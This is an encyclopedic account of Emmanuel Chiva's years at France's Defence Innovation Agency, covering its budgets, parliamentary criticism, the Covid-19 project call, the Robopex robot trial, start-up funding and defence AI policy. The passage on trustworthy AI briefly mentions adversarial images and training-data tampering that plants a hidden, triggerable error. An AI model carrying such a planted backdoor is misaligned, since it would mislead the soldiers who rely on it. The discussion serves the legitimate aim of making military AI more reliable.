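# Emmanuel Chiva at the head of France's Defence Innovation Agency, 2018–2022

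## Emmanuel Chiva and the agency he was given

Emmanuel Chiva, born in Paris in 1969, is a French biomathematician and simulation entrepreneur. From 1 September 2018 to the end of July 2022 he was the first director of the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), the innovation agency of the French armed forces ministry. He then ran French arms procurement until November 2025, and since March 2026 he has chaired Onera, the state aerospace research centre.

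The AID had about a hundred people, and its job was to get new technology to the French forces faster. Official figures for its budget range from about €730 million a year to €1.5 billion. A much bigger organisation had been spending most of that money before the agency was created.

### The weapons buyers

That organisation is the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the directorate that buys France's weapons. It dates from 1961, when de Gaulle wanted a nuclear deterrent and an independent arms industry to build it, and it still works mainly through big programmes: a submarine, a fighter, a missile. A team of engineers, buyers, lawyers and accountants runs each programme and answers for its performance, cost and schedule. Perrin and Guérini (2019), two senators who spent that year examining defence innovation, counted 9,600 people at the DGA, more than half of them engineers. (Later counts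 pass 10,000.)

The senators admired the DGA but had several complaints. Its engineers had tailored frigates and Rafale fighters so closely to what France wanted that the ships and planes were hard to export. New equipment spent too much time out of service. The A400M transport plane was far over budget and behind schedule.

Another complaint was about long-term defence research, most of which the DGA paid for through "upstream studies" (*études amont*). Critics had long said that the DGA ordered these studies to fit weapons it had already decided on, and so was not really exploring. The DGA could fairly point to some exceptions. In the late 1990s its engineers saw that the semiconductor gallium nitride would matter, and ten years later it went into better radar antennas for the Rafale.

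The ministry calls such long-term, commissioned work planned innovation. It suits technologies such as radar stealth, which has no civilian market, but works much less well for drones and software, where civilian firms are ahead. Slow contracting hampered open innovation, which means finding those firms' technology and adapting it for the forces. Perrin and Guérini estimate that a civilian or dual-use innovation (one with both civilian and military uses) has a life of four to six years, and that placing a public contract takes eighteen months to two years.

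Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, announced the agency on 16 March 2018. It was not obvious what the agency would be, and the opposition deputy Bastien Lachaud asked the minister about its status, staff and links with the DGA in a written question, *Agence de l'innovation de défense*. The ministry answered in September that the agency would belong to the DGA but be governed collegially, that it would propose innovation policy for the whole ministry, and that it would invent new tools for quick experiments. Parly had promised an agency "open to the outside", as Valpolini translates it in *Emmanuel Chiva appointed director of the newly created French Defence Innovation Agency*.

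### A career in simulation

Her choice of director fitted the promise. Chiva had never worked in the ministry, though he had spent two decades around it. For his doctorate, from the University of Paris VI in 1996, he modelled the network through which proteins regulate one another. The next year he joined MASA, a company in applied mathematics and robotics, where he built up a military simulation division. In 2007 he co-founded SILKAN, a firm in high-performance computing and simulation. From 2015 he was deputy managing director of AGUERIS, a SILKAN spin-off that trained the crews of armoured vehicles on simulators. Defense News noted that AGUERIS's parent, CMI Defence, was a Belgian maker of guns and turrets.

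Outside his companies, he chaired the research and innovation committee of GICAT, the trade body of the French land-defence industry, from 2014 to 2018. He had also been a naval reserve officer since 2007, advising the naval staff on artificial intelligence and other subjects. He therefore knew the DGA's work from the supplier's side and, to a lesser extent, from the user's.

According to the Direction générale de l'armement's *Emmanuel Chiva*, a one-page biography of 2022, he founded and led thirteen small and medium-sized firms in AI and military simulation, a figure that is hard to check. Press reports of his appointment in 2018 name only AGUERIS. Three companies usually appear on his record, and SILKAN is the only one he clearly co-founded. Subsidiaries might account for the rest, but without a list of the firms, the ministry's statement is the only evidence for the figure.

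Three months before he took the post, Chiva published an article on DIUx, the Pentagon's office for buying from Silicon Valley, and Perrin and Guérini reprinted parts of it. He was impressed that the office promised to start a project within sixty days and had a special form of contract that let it keep the promise. The French equivalent, a decree of December 2018, was modest. It let public buyers place innovative orders of up to €100,000 without competition, up from €25,000. The AID signed its first contract of this kind in March 2019.

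### How DirectIA chose an action

At MASA, Chiva worked on DirectIA, an AI engine for the behaviour of simulated characters. It had to solve the old problem of conflicting rules. A soldier under fire with an order, for example, meets the conditions of both "if someone shoots at you, take cover" and "if you have an order, carry it out". The programmer then has to write another rule to settle the conflict, and another for the next one.

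In *Motivational Graphs* (2003), a chapter in a handbook for game programmers, Chiva and three co-authors described a way round this, a cross between a rule system and a neural network. In outline it works like this:

1. The program reads the character's situation, both outside (enemy fire, nearby cover) and inside (fatigue, ammunition, current orders).
2. These readings raise or lower a set of motivations, each of which has a strength at that moment.
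3. Each motivation passes its strength along weighted links to the possible actions. A link can encourage an action or discourage it.
4. The program adds up what reaches each action and carries out the one with the highest total. The situation changes, and the cycle starts again.

In an invented example, a soldier has orders to reach a building across the street (motivation to advance: 0.6), is under fire (safety: 0.5), and is low on ammunition (resupply: 0.3). He can dash across, stay behind a wall, or crawl along it towards the building, past a crate of ammunition.

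The score for dashing is the urge to advance minus 0.8 times the urge for safety, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The score for staying put is the urge for safety minus half the urge to advance, or 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The score for crawling is half of each of the three motivations added together, or 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.7. He crawls, although crawling would not have ranked first under either of his two strongest motivations alone.

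When the shooting dies down, safety falls to 0.1. Crawling drops to 0.5 and dashing rises to 0.52, so he runs, even though nobody wrote a rule for him to run when the shooting stops.

MASA used DirectIA in *Conflict Zone*, a strategy game it made with Ubisoft in 2001. Between 2002 and 2005, Chiva co-wrote papers on DirectIA's use in military training. One was about reconstructing a tactical exercise, and another was about simulated commanders in a command-post trainer, where officers practise giving orders to units simulated by software. A third was about modelling crowds for urban crisis training.

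Motivational graphs are a form of AI, but not of machine learning, which is what most people now mean by the term. A designer picks the motivations, draws the links and sets the weights, whereas a machine-learning algorithm adjusts the weights itself, from examples or from a score. The designer can make a simulated soldier more timid by raising a number, and anyone who asks why the soldier crawled can trace the calculation back. But the soldier can take into account only what somebody thought to put in the graph, and no one could write such a graph to recognise a tank in a satellite image.

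### What the agency could do

Legally, the AID was a "service with national competence", the French term for a unit with a nationwide remit but no legal personality. It answered to the armaments chief, who heads the DGA. The founding decree gave it four tasks: carry out the ministry's innovation policy, coordinate the research of the various staffs and directorates, run the funding schemes, and arrange partnerships at home and abroad. It could place its own contracts. It also took over supervision of Onera and the Franco-German research institute at Saint-Louis, and shared in supervising the dual-use research of the atomic energy commission and the space agency.

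The armaments chief also chaired the steering committee, where the armed forces and the ministry's directorates had seats. Parly added four outsiders, including an astrophysicist and a strategy executive from the tyre maker Michelin.

Chiva told the Senate in February 2019 that he had a little over a hundred staff, while Giraud and Cornut-Gentille (2019), in *Défense*, a budget report for the National Assembly, gave a ministry figure of 83. The difference comes from 22 people who managed upstream studies alongside the 83 who belonged to the agency for daily purposes, according to the Agence de l'innovation de défense's first annual report, *Innovation de défense Bilan d'activités 2019*. The first sixty or so staff had come mostly from offices that the agency absorbed.

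One of those offices handled participatory innovation, projects that the ministry's own personnel propose and carry out. It had existed since 1988 and had supported about 1,600 projects, recently about sixty a year. Participatory innovation was the third strand of the agency's work, alongside planned and open innovation, and the senators worried that the attention given to start-ups would overshadow it. In a brochure, the Agence de l'innovation de défense divided the same work into four kinds of project, with academic research as the fourth.

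Chiva liked to compare the agency to an orchestra conductor, who does not play every instrument. At the February hearing, he said that purchasing was the obstacle because there was a break between experimentation and scaling up, the step from a successful trial to equipment that the forces buy in quantity and use. He wanted the ministry to give up "zero risk" and learn to manage risk. He gave the senators four signs by which to judge him: innovations in use on operations, satisfied users, money well spent, and a successful "graft" between the agency and the rest of the ministry.

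### Whose money it was

Several budget figures circulated, and they measure different things. French budgets also count commitments (what the state agrees to pay, often over several years) separately from payments.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| about €730 million | upstream studies, per year, when the agency began |
| €890 million | commitments made in 2019 |
| €733 million | payments made in 2019 |
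| €1 billion | target for upstream studies by 2022 |
| €1.2 billion | 2019 total, with subsidies to research bodies and schools |
| €1.5 billion | the wider total again, from 2022 |

The billion that Defense News gave as the agency's budget in September 2018 was therefore a target four years away, and the €1.5 billion in the brochure includes money that the AID mostly passed on to others. On that wider basis, the Senate report's figures for 2019 add up to €1.22 billion: €758.5 million for upstream studies, €104.7 million for Onera's subsidy, €18.7 million for the Saint-Louis institute's, €159.2 million for four engineering schools and €179.5 million for dual-use research.

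Very little of the money was new. Funding for upstream studies had been €723.2 million in 2018, and the agency's first full year added €35 million, an increase of about 5 percent. Funding had already reached €748 million in 2013. Most of the growth was planned for later, with about €270 million a year extra by 2022, and the senators doubted that it would survive the next budget squeeze.

The agency did commit money faster. In the annual report, Chiva claimed that commitments had risen 20% with no extra staff, from €765 million in 2018 to €890 million. The rise was actually 16%, still substantial for a year of reorganisation. But the money went to the usual areas. Aeronautics and missiles received €301 million, intelligence and information systems €197 million, and nuclear deterrence €152 million. The budget line for "innovation and cross-cutting technologies", which covered open innovation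 among other things, received €153 million.

### The senators' warning

Perrin and Guérini published their report in July 2019. They thought Chiva was the right man and wanted him to have more power. They wrote that 85% of the billion planned for upstream studies in 2022 would go to planned innovation and 15% to open innovation. Until then, a strategy directorate inside the DGA had managed all of it. If the AID ended up running only the 15%, the reform would have failed.

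*Innovation de défense*, a four-page summary by senators Perrin and Guérini (2019), begins with a structural concern: the agency was under the DGA's authority and depended on it for money. The ministry had for a time considered a separate directorate under the minister. The senators did not insist on this, since each arrangement had drawbacks, but they did insist that the agency be autonomous in its work.

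Four of their twelve recommendations dealt with funding and buying. They wanted the ministry to judge its buyers on more than cost and delay, to make failed projects cheap to stop, and to spare research from budget freezes, because a start-up cannot wait until December for its money. They also wanted small firms to get access to upstream studies, whose ten largest recipients in 2017 had been companies and institutes such as Thales, Dassault and Onera itself. They cited an innovative helmet from 2013 that had passed its technical checks, but the contract amendment to buy it was still unsigned six years later.

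The senators were just as firm that open innovation should not grow at the expense of planned research, and their main worry was Onera. Its German counterpart's state subsidy had risen from €110 million, about the same as Onera's, to €170 million. Onera's pay was falling behind the private sector's. Its 2017–2021 contract with the state did not let it hire more people, even though it was profitable again and had orders to fill. Because it had to earn so much of its income from outside contracts, its staff put those ahead of basic research. The senators asked the government to raise the subsidy and renegotiate the contract with the state before 2021.

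That autumn, the ministry gave a partial answer to a budget question from the Assembly. It said that a change to Onera's contract was "under study" because space surveillance, hypersonic flight and the future combat aircraft would give the centre a larger role. It did not give a sum or a date.

### The deputies' first-year review

In October 2019 the Assembly's reviewers, Giraud and Cornut-Gentille, complained that they could not tell from the budget documents what the agency cost to run or what it paid its outside contractors. The agency took its running costs from the upstream-studies budget line for cross-cutting technologies, which Parliament had voted mainly for other purposes.

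The deputies criticised the Innovation Défense Lab most strongly. This was a meeting and working space near the ministry that a private company, Starburst, ran under contract. The contract required regular satisfaction polls and statistics. When the deputies asked for them, Chiva had none, and said he preferred the contractor to do the work it was there for. His preference is understandable, but the lack of polls was awkward because he had named satisfied users as a sign of success. The agency could report some 4,500 visitors, and its own Lab team had 21 projects, two of them finished. The Lab's Twitter account, which Chiva had recommended as the way to reach innovators, had 236 followers and had posted five times, most recently the previous December.

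The deputies also noted that the ministry expected its measure of how fast defence technologies mature to worsen in 2019 and 2020, when one might have hoped for a sharp improvement. This criticism seems weaker, because the figures for both years were targets and, as the deputies partly conceded, upstream studies take years to show results.

Their point about open innovation is harder to dismiss. The agency had set up a cell to find start-ups that had never thought of selling to the military, and hired a consultancy to help design it. A year after the AID opened, the cell consisted of its head and one officer.

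## Open innovation: the Covid-19 call, the Robopex trial and start-up finance

A cell of two people could not search very widely, but in the spring of 2020 outsiders came to the agency. On 19 March, two days into France's first Covid-19 lockdown, the AID offered €10 million for projects that could help against the virus. When the call closed on 12 April, the agency had received 2,584 proposals requesting a total of €1.15 billion.

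Chiva presented the figures to the National Assembly's defence committee on 3 June. The minutes of that hearing, *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (Assemblée nationale, 2020), are the fullest account of the call, though nearly all the numbers in them come from Chiva himself.

### The Covid-19 call

Proposals came through the single entry point (*guichet unique*), a desk that had received outside proposals for the whole ministry since January 2019 and forwarded each to the right office. For this call, the agency added a simplified online form, which Chiva hoped to keep.

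Four teams then worked through the files in turn. Team Alpha checked each proposal against the basic conditions of the call and rejected 82%. Team Bravo studied each remaining proposal and backed it, dropped it or asked for more detail. Team Charlie worked out how people would use the surviving projects and gave final approval, and Team Delta drew up the contracts. The reviewers considered each project's likely effect on the crisis, its credibility and whether it could be ready in time. They gave extra credit for possible military use later.

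| Stage | Proposals | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Received by 12 April | 2,584 | 100% |
| Past the first filter | about 465 | 18% |
| Kept | 37 | 1.4% |
| Contract signed by 3 June | 22 | 0.9% |

About one proposal in seventy succeeded, and the agency granted less than 1% of the money requested. It could hardly have granted more, because its €10 million budget would have paid in full for only 22 requests of the average size, about €445,000. The agency passed some of the other 2,547 proposals to other ministries or to the national research agency, and it sent all those about masks to the state's enterprise directorate. Chiva did not say how many it had passed on and how many it had turned down.

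He described the call as entirely open innovation, since most applicants came from the health sector and had never dealt with the ministry. But a third of the winning projects came from the ministry's own personnel, who received a little over €2 million, while private-sector projects shared €7.9 million.

The process was unusually fast for the ministry. Decisions took five days on average, while more than a hundred proposals were arriving daily, and a steering committee met every day to settle the hard cases. Contracts then took an average of 6 to 20 days, compared with the eighteen months to two years that the senators had found to be normal. The agency signed the first contract on 31 March, twelve days after the launch.

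It managed this by pairing each project manager with a buyer and using simplified contract templates, the emergency purchasing rules and the decree of December 2018. Six of the eleven buyers were volunteers from other parts of the DGA, which would be hard to repeat in an ordinary year.

The average also excludes the 15 of the 37 contracts that were still unsigned more than seven weeks after the call closed. Bastien Lachaud, the deputy who had questioned the minister about the agency in 2018, asked why Chiva had announced the projects to the press before he was sure of them. Chiva answered that he had told the press which contracts were pending and had a reserve list if any fell through.

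The ministry had been supporting BforCure, a small firm with a portable machine for PCR tests, since 2013, which may help explain the quick decision to fund it. The firm had received ASTRID and ASTRID Maturation, two grants for dual-use research, and then RAPID, a grant for smaller companies with dual-use products. One deputy put its award from the Covid-19 call at €1.8 million, which would be more than a fifth of the private-sector money. Chiva used the case to argue that open and planned innovation complement each other. That is reasonable, but it also means that one of the call's largest awards went to a company the ministry already knew.

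In *Defence Innovation*, a paper for the French think tank IRIS, Devaux and Schnitzler (2020) judged the call an incontestable success but thought that haste had sometimes hurt industrial strategy. Their example is NG Biotech's blood test, the first project chosen. The public heard that the test was entirely French, but its key elements came from abroad. Chiva had assured the deputies that his staff looked at where applicants' capital came from and whether France could make the products, including the chemical reagents.

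The agency's money covered development and preparation for manufacture. Any mass orders would have to come later from the ministry or other public bodies, and evidence of such an order for any of the 37 is hard to find. The health ministry did select WaKED-Co, a tool for sorting scientific papers on the virus. MakAir, a cheap ventilator designed by a group of 350 academics, was ready, but the shortage in France had already eased by June. Chiva suggested that it might be sold in Africa or used on navy ships without an intensive-care room.

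### Five robot mules

The agency had already got into trouble once over foreign parts. Late in 2019 the defence news site Army Recognition reported that the AID was about to order five to eight robot mules, unmanned vehicles that carry loads for infantry, for more than €1 million. The supplier was the Israeli company Roboteam, working with the French firm GACI. They had beaten several French bidders, including Safran, Nexter, the vehicle maker Arquus, and the CNIM group, which had teamed up with the Estonian robot maker Milrem.

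Robopex was the French version of Roboteam's Probot. Overt Defense's *French Army to Purchase Roboteam Probot UGVs* (2019) gives its weight as 410 kg and its load as more than 700 kg. It could run for eight hours on a charge, and could follow a soldier, drive itself between GPS points or be operated from up to 500 metres away. The army wanted to try it in the Sahel with Operation Barkhane, the French campaign against jihadist groups there.

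At the June hearing, the deputy Jean-Jacques Ferrara called the choice an error and asked Chiva to guarantee that it would not happen again. Lachaud added that the equipment was second-hand. Chiva defended the decision, saying that the agency had held a European competition and that the winner was a wholly French firm that would assemble Israeli parts in France, just as a company might build a computer from Chinese parts. He said the agency was paying for a trial of five robots, not equipping the army. The minutes record no answer to Lachaud's point about second-hand equipment.

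He was right about the contractor, but his comparison with a computer is less convincing because GACI seems to have been assembling another company's robot. Two years later, the ministry was calling the machines Probots.

In February 2022 François Cornut-Gentille, one of the deputies who had reviewed the agency's first year, pointed out that it had heavily publicised the launch of the Robopex trial and then published nothing about the results. The answer to his question, *Bilan de l'expérimentation des robots mules*, came that May. Four robots, not five, had served in the Sahel from March to June 2021. The trial had been planned for the summer of 2020, and it took well over a year to put a robot in the field under a contract that Chiva had praised for its speed. The pandemic may explain some of the delay.

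The army found the robots useful for infantry who spend a long time away from their combat vehicles, but advised against towing them to the area of operations behind one. Electric robots also needed their own charging equipment, which was too great a burden in places without infrastructure. This problem probably did not surprise Chiva, who had remarked three months before the trial, in an interview with the business magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, that northern Mali had no charging stations (*Nous visons les entreprises qui ont un potentiel dual*, 2020).

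Estonian soldiers in Mali had already been using Milrem's hybrid THeMIS robot for several months. According to the security news site iHLS, it had covered 1,200 km in more than 330 hours and received very positive feedback. The French trial was meant partly to show which class of robot suited which task, and a trial of a single model could show this only to a limited extent.

Still, Chiva had promised an experiment, and the army used what it learned to draw up requirements for later stages of Scorpion, its programme for new armoured vehicles and the network that links them. These covered performance, transport and how a robot should work with a parent vehicle. The four Probots went to army units, including a new robotics section called Vulcain. The ministry did not mention an order for more.

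### Hunting and fishing

Chiva often described open innovation as "hunting and fishing". Fishing meant waiting for proposals at the single entry point, and hunting meant sending out the small scouting cell. He told L'Usine Nouvelle that his scouts went to trade fairs, business incubators and cosmetics shows, because skin-care research might help soldiers with severe burns. The scouts had found SEAir, which makes retractable foils that lift a boat's hull out of the water, and Chiva expected a special-forces craft to use the foils.

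He was looking for companies already established in a civilian market, which would not need the ministry's orders to survive. Few companies fit this description. Dual-use technologies are common enough, but Polytechnique Insights' *Innovation in defence* notes that truly dual-use companies are rare.

*La création de l'Agence de l'innovation de défense* (Colin and Dumez, 2024) draws on 37 interviews carried out by two management researchers, including 13 with small firms and start-ups. One start-up founder said that a single entry point also means a bottleneck, since no one desk could judge every subject. Others sent in a file and then also approached the forces through other channels. An agency member recalled a survey in which 47% of start-ups did not want to work in defence. Some objected on ethical grounds or distrusted the state as a customer, and others had never considered it.

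One interviewee was harsher, saying that the best start-ups ignore calls for projects because they know nothing comes of them. He had taken part in outside discussions about creating the agency, which had produced a proposal for a small body independent of the DGA, so he may have had reasons to be disappointed with the result. The Covid-19 call is at least a partial counter-example, because the emergency drew in people who would not normally have applied.

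A proposal could also stall for lack of an operational sponsor, someone in the forces who would vouch for it. At the June hearing, the deputy Sereine Mauborgne complained that a small air-purification company had struggled to get a free trial. Chiva explained that the agency had needed to find such a sponsor and that the entry point was still taking shape at the time. The company got its contract on 4 May 2020, through the Covid-19 call.

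When L'Usine Nouvelle asked Chiva why the drone maker Parrot found the ministry hard to work with, he said he was surprised. He said the agency met with companies like Parrot and was looking at how to use their technology.

### Money for start-ups

Grants and trials do not sustain a company for long, but Chiva told the deputies that French investors avoided defence for what they called ethical reasons, and above all to protect their image. The state already had one fund to fill the gap, Definvest, which the ministry created in 2017 with €50 million to buy shares in small companies that matter to defence. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, runs it with the DGA, and the AID helped steer it. The fund's endowment reached €100 million in 2022.

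Parly announced a second fund, Definnov, in January 2020. Chiva told L'Usine Nouvelle that he would launch it with €200 million at the agency's innovation forum that December. The fund, which became the Fonds innovation défense, would invest in fields such as quantum technology, AI, energy and materials, whereas Definvest protected suppliers that the forces already relied on.

Chiva based his argument for owning shares on the case of Photonis, a French maker of night-vision components that the American group Teledyne was trying to buy in 2020. He told the deputies that the state could have anticipated the problem if it had been party to the shareholders' agreement. Such an agreement can give even a small investor early warning of a sale and a say in it. The government can also block a foreign takeover on security grounds, and in July 2020 it lowered the threshold for reviewing non-European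 investors from 25% of the voting rights to 10%. But a company still needs another source of funding after the government blocks a buyer.

The agency did not want control either. Tiegna and Haye (2023), in *Les lois de programmation militaire et l'innovation*, a report for Parliament's science and technology office, describe how its scouting cell listed more than 400 start-ups in a year and chose 11 for joint development. The state would take a stake and a seat on the board. Anything more would have looked like "predation", and might have confined the company to a defence market too small to support it. But this leaves a start-up free to follow its civilian customers, whose needs may differ from the army's.

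The timing of investment was another difficulty. In June 2020 Chiva wanted the state to invest as early as possible, but by December he was describing his targets as firms already established in their main market. The think tank Institut Montaigne, in *Innovation de défense: des instruments à renforcer* (2023), recalls that the Senate had criticised Definvest in 2019 for investing too late, because young companies most needed help with their first demonstrators. The institute itself argued that public support relied too much on grants at the start of a project and faded afterwards. The two criticisms are compatible if the gap lies after the research grant and before the company is solid enough for an investor.

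In an interview with the business daily La Tribune the following autumn, Chiva said his aim was to keep start-ups in France (*Notre objectif est de garder les startups en France*, 2021). He said that Thales, MBDA, Naval Group and other large contractors had reorganised to work with start-ups, and he pointed to Centurion, a framework contract for infantry equipment. Safran and Thales held the contract and could bring smaller companies into it.

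This is probably the most practical way for a small firm to supply the army in quantity, since the large contractors build most of what the army buys. However, Devaux and Schnitzler observed that when a company develops something with a state grant, contractors further up the supply chain often capture the rights to it later through defence contracts.

### Passage to scale

Chiva had said in February 2019 that the difficulty lay in getting from a trial to a large order. Devaux and Schnitzler reported the following year that about 30% of the products backed by RAPID had found a defence market, and that projects from the regional innovation clusters had done much worse. RAPID dates from 2009, so the agency inherited most of this record. The record is not obviously bad, because a state that backs risky ideas should expect many of them to fail. But the two researchers worried that good ideas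 were failing too. Mountain troops, for example, had quickly acquired paragliders and tested them successfully, but then had to give them up because no military standard covered them.

Devaux and Schnitzler blamed the way the ministry runs its weapons programmes. Officials reach senior posts by managing big programmes, and an unproven component can only put a programme at risk. The ministry also lacked platforms for testing new technology that a programme had not already adopted. It could do better when it knew exactly what it wanted. The goal of CAROTTE, a 2012 robotics challenge, was a machine that could map an enclosed space, and within two years the forces had bought small exploration robots and sent them on operations. Devaux and Schnitzler feared that pressure for quick results kept the agency from working this way, and that it was choosing subjects that appealed to the media.

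Tiegna and Haye found the same gap in 2023. Engineers grade a technology's maturity from 1 to 9, and what the two call the "valley of death" runs from about 4 to 6, when the work is too applied for a research laboratory but still too risky for a manufacturer. They thought it was too early to judge the agency fully, but their first recommendation was to accept more risk and improve the means of scaling up projects.

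By early 2022 the agency had kept 950 of some 2,500 projects, or 38%, a total that must exclude the 2,584 Covid-19 proposals. It approved 134 projects to adapt civilian technology in 2021, and the number had risen to 158 by 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture*. These figures cover projects the agency accepted and don't show how many led to equipment that the forces bought. Eight large groups still received 70% of the money for upstream studies, including 27% for Thales alone, though some of the groups' share reached smaller firms as subcontractors. Mid-sized companies were too small for the DGA's big programmes and too big for schemes that the agency had first designed for start-ups.

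Institut Montaigne reached similar conclusions a month later. It wanted the agency to stay involved in projects beyond their first phase, and state buyers, who habitually put budget security first, to be more open to start-ups.

It is less clear whether more independence from the DGA would help. Tiegna and Haye wanted Parliament to keep the option open and review it midway through the 2024–2030 military budget law. Chiva used to call the agency a "quantum object" because it was both inside and outside the DGA, and several of the people Colin and Dumez interviewed thought the arrangement was good. A separate agency might take risks more freely, but it would still need the DGA's programme managers to put what it found into a vehicle or a ship.

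## Defence AI and the Red Team of science-fiction writers

In AI too, the agency could bring people together and pay for research, but the DGA ran most of the programmes that would use the results. Florence Parly set out the ministry's AI policy in a speech on 5 April 2019, and a coordination cell opened at the AID on 1 July. The full strategy followed in September in the ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), which recommended creating the cell that had opened two months earlier.

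### Seven areas for AI

The strategy names seven priority areas and describes what AI might do in each.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision support | plan a route for each vehicle, and a new one if the ground has changed |
| Collaborative combat | let a radio use frequencies that an ally has left free for the moment |
| Cyberdefence and digital influence | spot an intruder in a network before any damage is done |
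| Logistics and maintenance | replace parts according to their actual wear |
| Intelligence | filter and translate material before an analyst reads it |
| Robotics and autonomy | have several robots share out a patrol |
| Administration and health | process invoices, or monitor soldiers' fatigue |

The ministry expected early gains from AI in logistics and maintenance because civilian companies were already using it there. For personnel or accounting, it could buy the same software as any large organisation. But civilian companies were not writing software to interpret sonar or military radar, so the ministry would have to pay for that itself.

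The underlying algorithms were mostly open source in either case, but companies guarded their training data and model settings, so France would need its own. The ministry placed France in a second tier of AI powers, with Germany, Britain, Israel and a few others, well behind the United States and China. It proposed to aim for superiority in a few niches.

It planned to spend more than €700 million on AI equipment and upstream studies between 2019 and 2025. Nearly €430 million of this would go to the studies, or about €61 million a year. That is around 8% of what France spent on upstream studies in 2019, and well under half of what the agency committed to nuclear deterrence that year.

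### What the coordination cell could decide

The cell, known by its French initials, CCIAD, had about ten members under Michaël Krajecki, a professor who joined the agency in July 2019. The members came from different parts of the ministry and kept their links with those departments. Their job was to follow AI projects across the ministry, suggest new ones, organise training and arrange partnerships with research bodies.

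Krajecki reported to the armaments chief's steering committee, which set the direction, and a separate commission dealt with data. The DGA was to assign one of its own AI architects or experts to every weapons programme that contained AI. The ministry thought it would need about 200 AI specialists by 2023, 130 of them at the DGA. Krajecki could point out that two projects overlapped, but he had no evident means of making a fighter or frigate programme adopt an algorithm.

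The strategy gave the cell one task that might have brought it real influence. The cell was to oversee ways of linking research contracts to purchases, so that AI could get past the trial stage, but the DGA made the purchases.

### Trustworthy AI

The ministry wanted AI that soldiers could rely on, with no "black box" effect and with a human still responsible for what it did. Its concern about reliability was justified, because changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition system misread a picture, and someone who tampers with the training data can plant an error to trigger at will.

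Under the proposed method, engineers begin at the design stage by listing the functions the AI will perform and assessing how serious a failure in each would be. They then decide which techniques they may use. A chart in the strategy compares rule-based systems, neural networks, and neural networks constrained by another algorithm, for functions that range from recommending films to keeping an aircraft safe in flight. Some combinations are acceptable, while others need extra precautions, such as a person who approves the result at a certain stage. The ministry would not allow some combinations at all given current knowledge.

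This is sensible, but it depends on knowing how reliable a neural network is, and the ministry admitted that existing safety standards for critical software did not suit such networks. Those standards cover how engineers write a program as well as how it performs. A network gets most of its behaviour from its training data, so engineers learn much less from inspecting its code than they would with a hand-built system such as DirectIA. Trustworthy AI was therefore still mainly a research aim in 2019.

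According to the ministère des Armées' *Document de référence de l'orientation de l'innovation de défense en bref* (2020), the cell would concentrate on research into AI that was robust, explainable and certified. The AI also had to be compact enough to fit in a vehicle or weapon, and to need little data and energy. The national metrology laboratory was to help design the tests, and in 2019 the cell sent large manufacturers the first version of a specification guide. The ministry did not give a separate sum for trustworthy AI in either document, so it is hard to tell how much of the €430 million went to it.

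### ARTEMIS and the research projects

A Rafale produces 40 terabytes of data per hour, according to the ministry, and the forces had nowhere suitable to process that much. The ministry's answer was ARTEMIS, a platform for handling very large quantities of data and training algorithms on them. Its second phase began in May 2019. According to the Agence de l'innovation de défense, the contractors would build a demonstrator and test it on intelligence, aircraft maintenance and cyber threat analysis. The contract was an "innovative partnership", which lets a public buyer pay for development and then purchase the result without a new competition. On paper, it therefore already provided for moving from a demonstrator to large-scale use.

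The ministry planned to test uses on ARTEMIS in 2020 and put it into production in 2021, but the programme ran late. At a hearing in January 2025, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the programme, which Thales and Atos were running, still had no concrete results (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

The witness, Bertrand Rondepierre, director of the ministry's new AI agency, had himself designed ARTEMIS in 2015. He accepted blame and said that he and his colleagues had probably been right "a little too early", before the technology was mature. That may explain the slow start, but it explains less well why the ministry, four years after the design, still thought production was only two years away.

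The agency's other AI work was smaller in scale. It opened a fast-track call for AI projects in December 2018 and signed an agreement with Inria, the national computer-science institute, a year later. In March 2020 it launched a drone-swarm challenge with engineering schools. It also funded doctoral research, with about 130 new theses a year across all fields, not just AI, according to Chiva.

The DGA and the national research agency set up two competitions. In MALIN, which began in December 2017, six teams spent three years trying to locate people indoors without GPS. An algorithm might, for example, use the way a soldier walks to correct the estimated path. The organisers measured each team's performance in regular trials of increasing difficulty. The other competition, DEFALS, was about detecting doctored images. Repeated trials of this kind were probably the most direct evidence of reliability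 that the ministry was paying for, although a system that works in a test building may still fail in combat.

### Who decides to fire

The ministry said that France did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons that completely escaped human control in defining and carrying out their mission. Parly (2019) wrote in Defense News that "Terminator will never march down the Champs-Elysées on Bastille Day." She added that such weapons were of no operational interest to a country whose forces obey international law.

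At the same time, France opposed a preventive ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that such weapons did not yet exist, and that banning them in advance would not settle the legal and ethical problems they raise. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that a country loses little by outlawing a weapon it has promised never to use.

France's promise covers only weapons that are "fully" or "completely" autonomous, so France could still build a missile that chooses among targets inside an area an officer has marked out. The ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body that the 2019 strategy had called for, made this distinction explicit in April 2021, when it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions.

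In 2025, Rondepierre told the deputies that if the enemy jams the radio link, no one can approve a drone's strike at the last moment, so the commander must set beforehand when it may fire and how it must behave. He regarded this as human control, because the commander remains responsible. Whether this control is sufficient depends on how well the commander can foresee what the drone will encounter, which is again a question of reliability.

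Chiva's own statements on autonomous weapons from his years at the agency are hard to find, and the ministry's line, which he had to carry out, is not evidence of his views. In his editorial for the agency's first annual report, he called AI an "essential" field, mentioned ARTEMIS and the new cell, and referred readers to Parly's speech for the policy, but did not discuss lethal force or the reliability of algorithms.

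In a December 2020 interview with L'Usine Nouvelle, Chiva argued that the ministry had to detect sooner which foreign and civilian technologies might reach the battlefield, so that it could assess their military use and prepare countermeasures. He wanted scouts and trials for this work, and also novelists to help anticipate the more distant future.

### The Red Team

The Red Team was a group of science-fiction writers, illustrators and designers who invented threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. The name comes from military exercises, in which the red team plays the enemy. The ministère des Armées, in Chiva's official biography, credits him with creating the group.

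The ministry first mentioned the idea in the summer of 2019, and Parly announced the call for tenders that December. Twelve organisations applied to recruit and run the team. The agency shortlisted three and asked each to give a day-long demonstration. Université PSL in Paris won. Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l'appel public à la concurrence* reported that the agency would oversee the work with the armed forces staff, the DGA and the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy.

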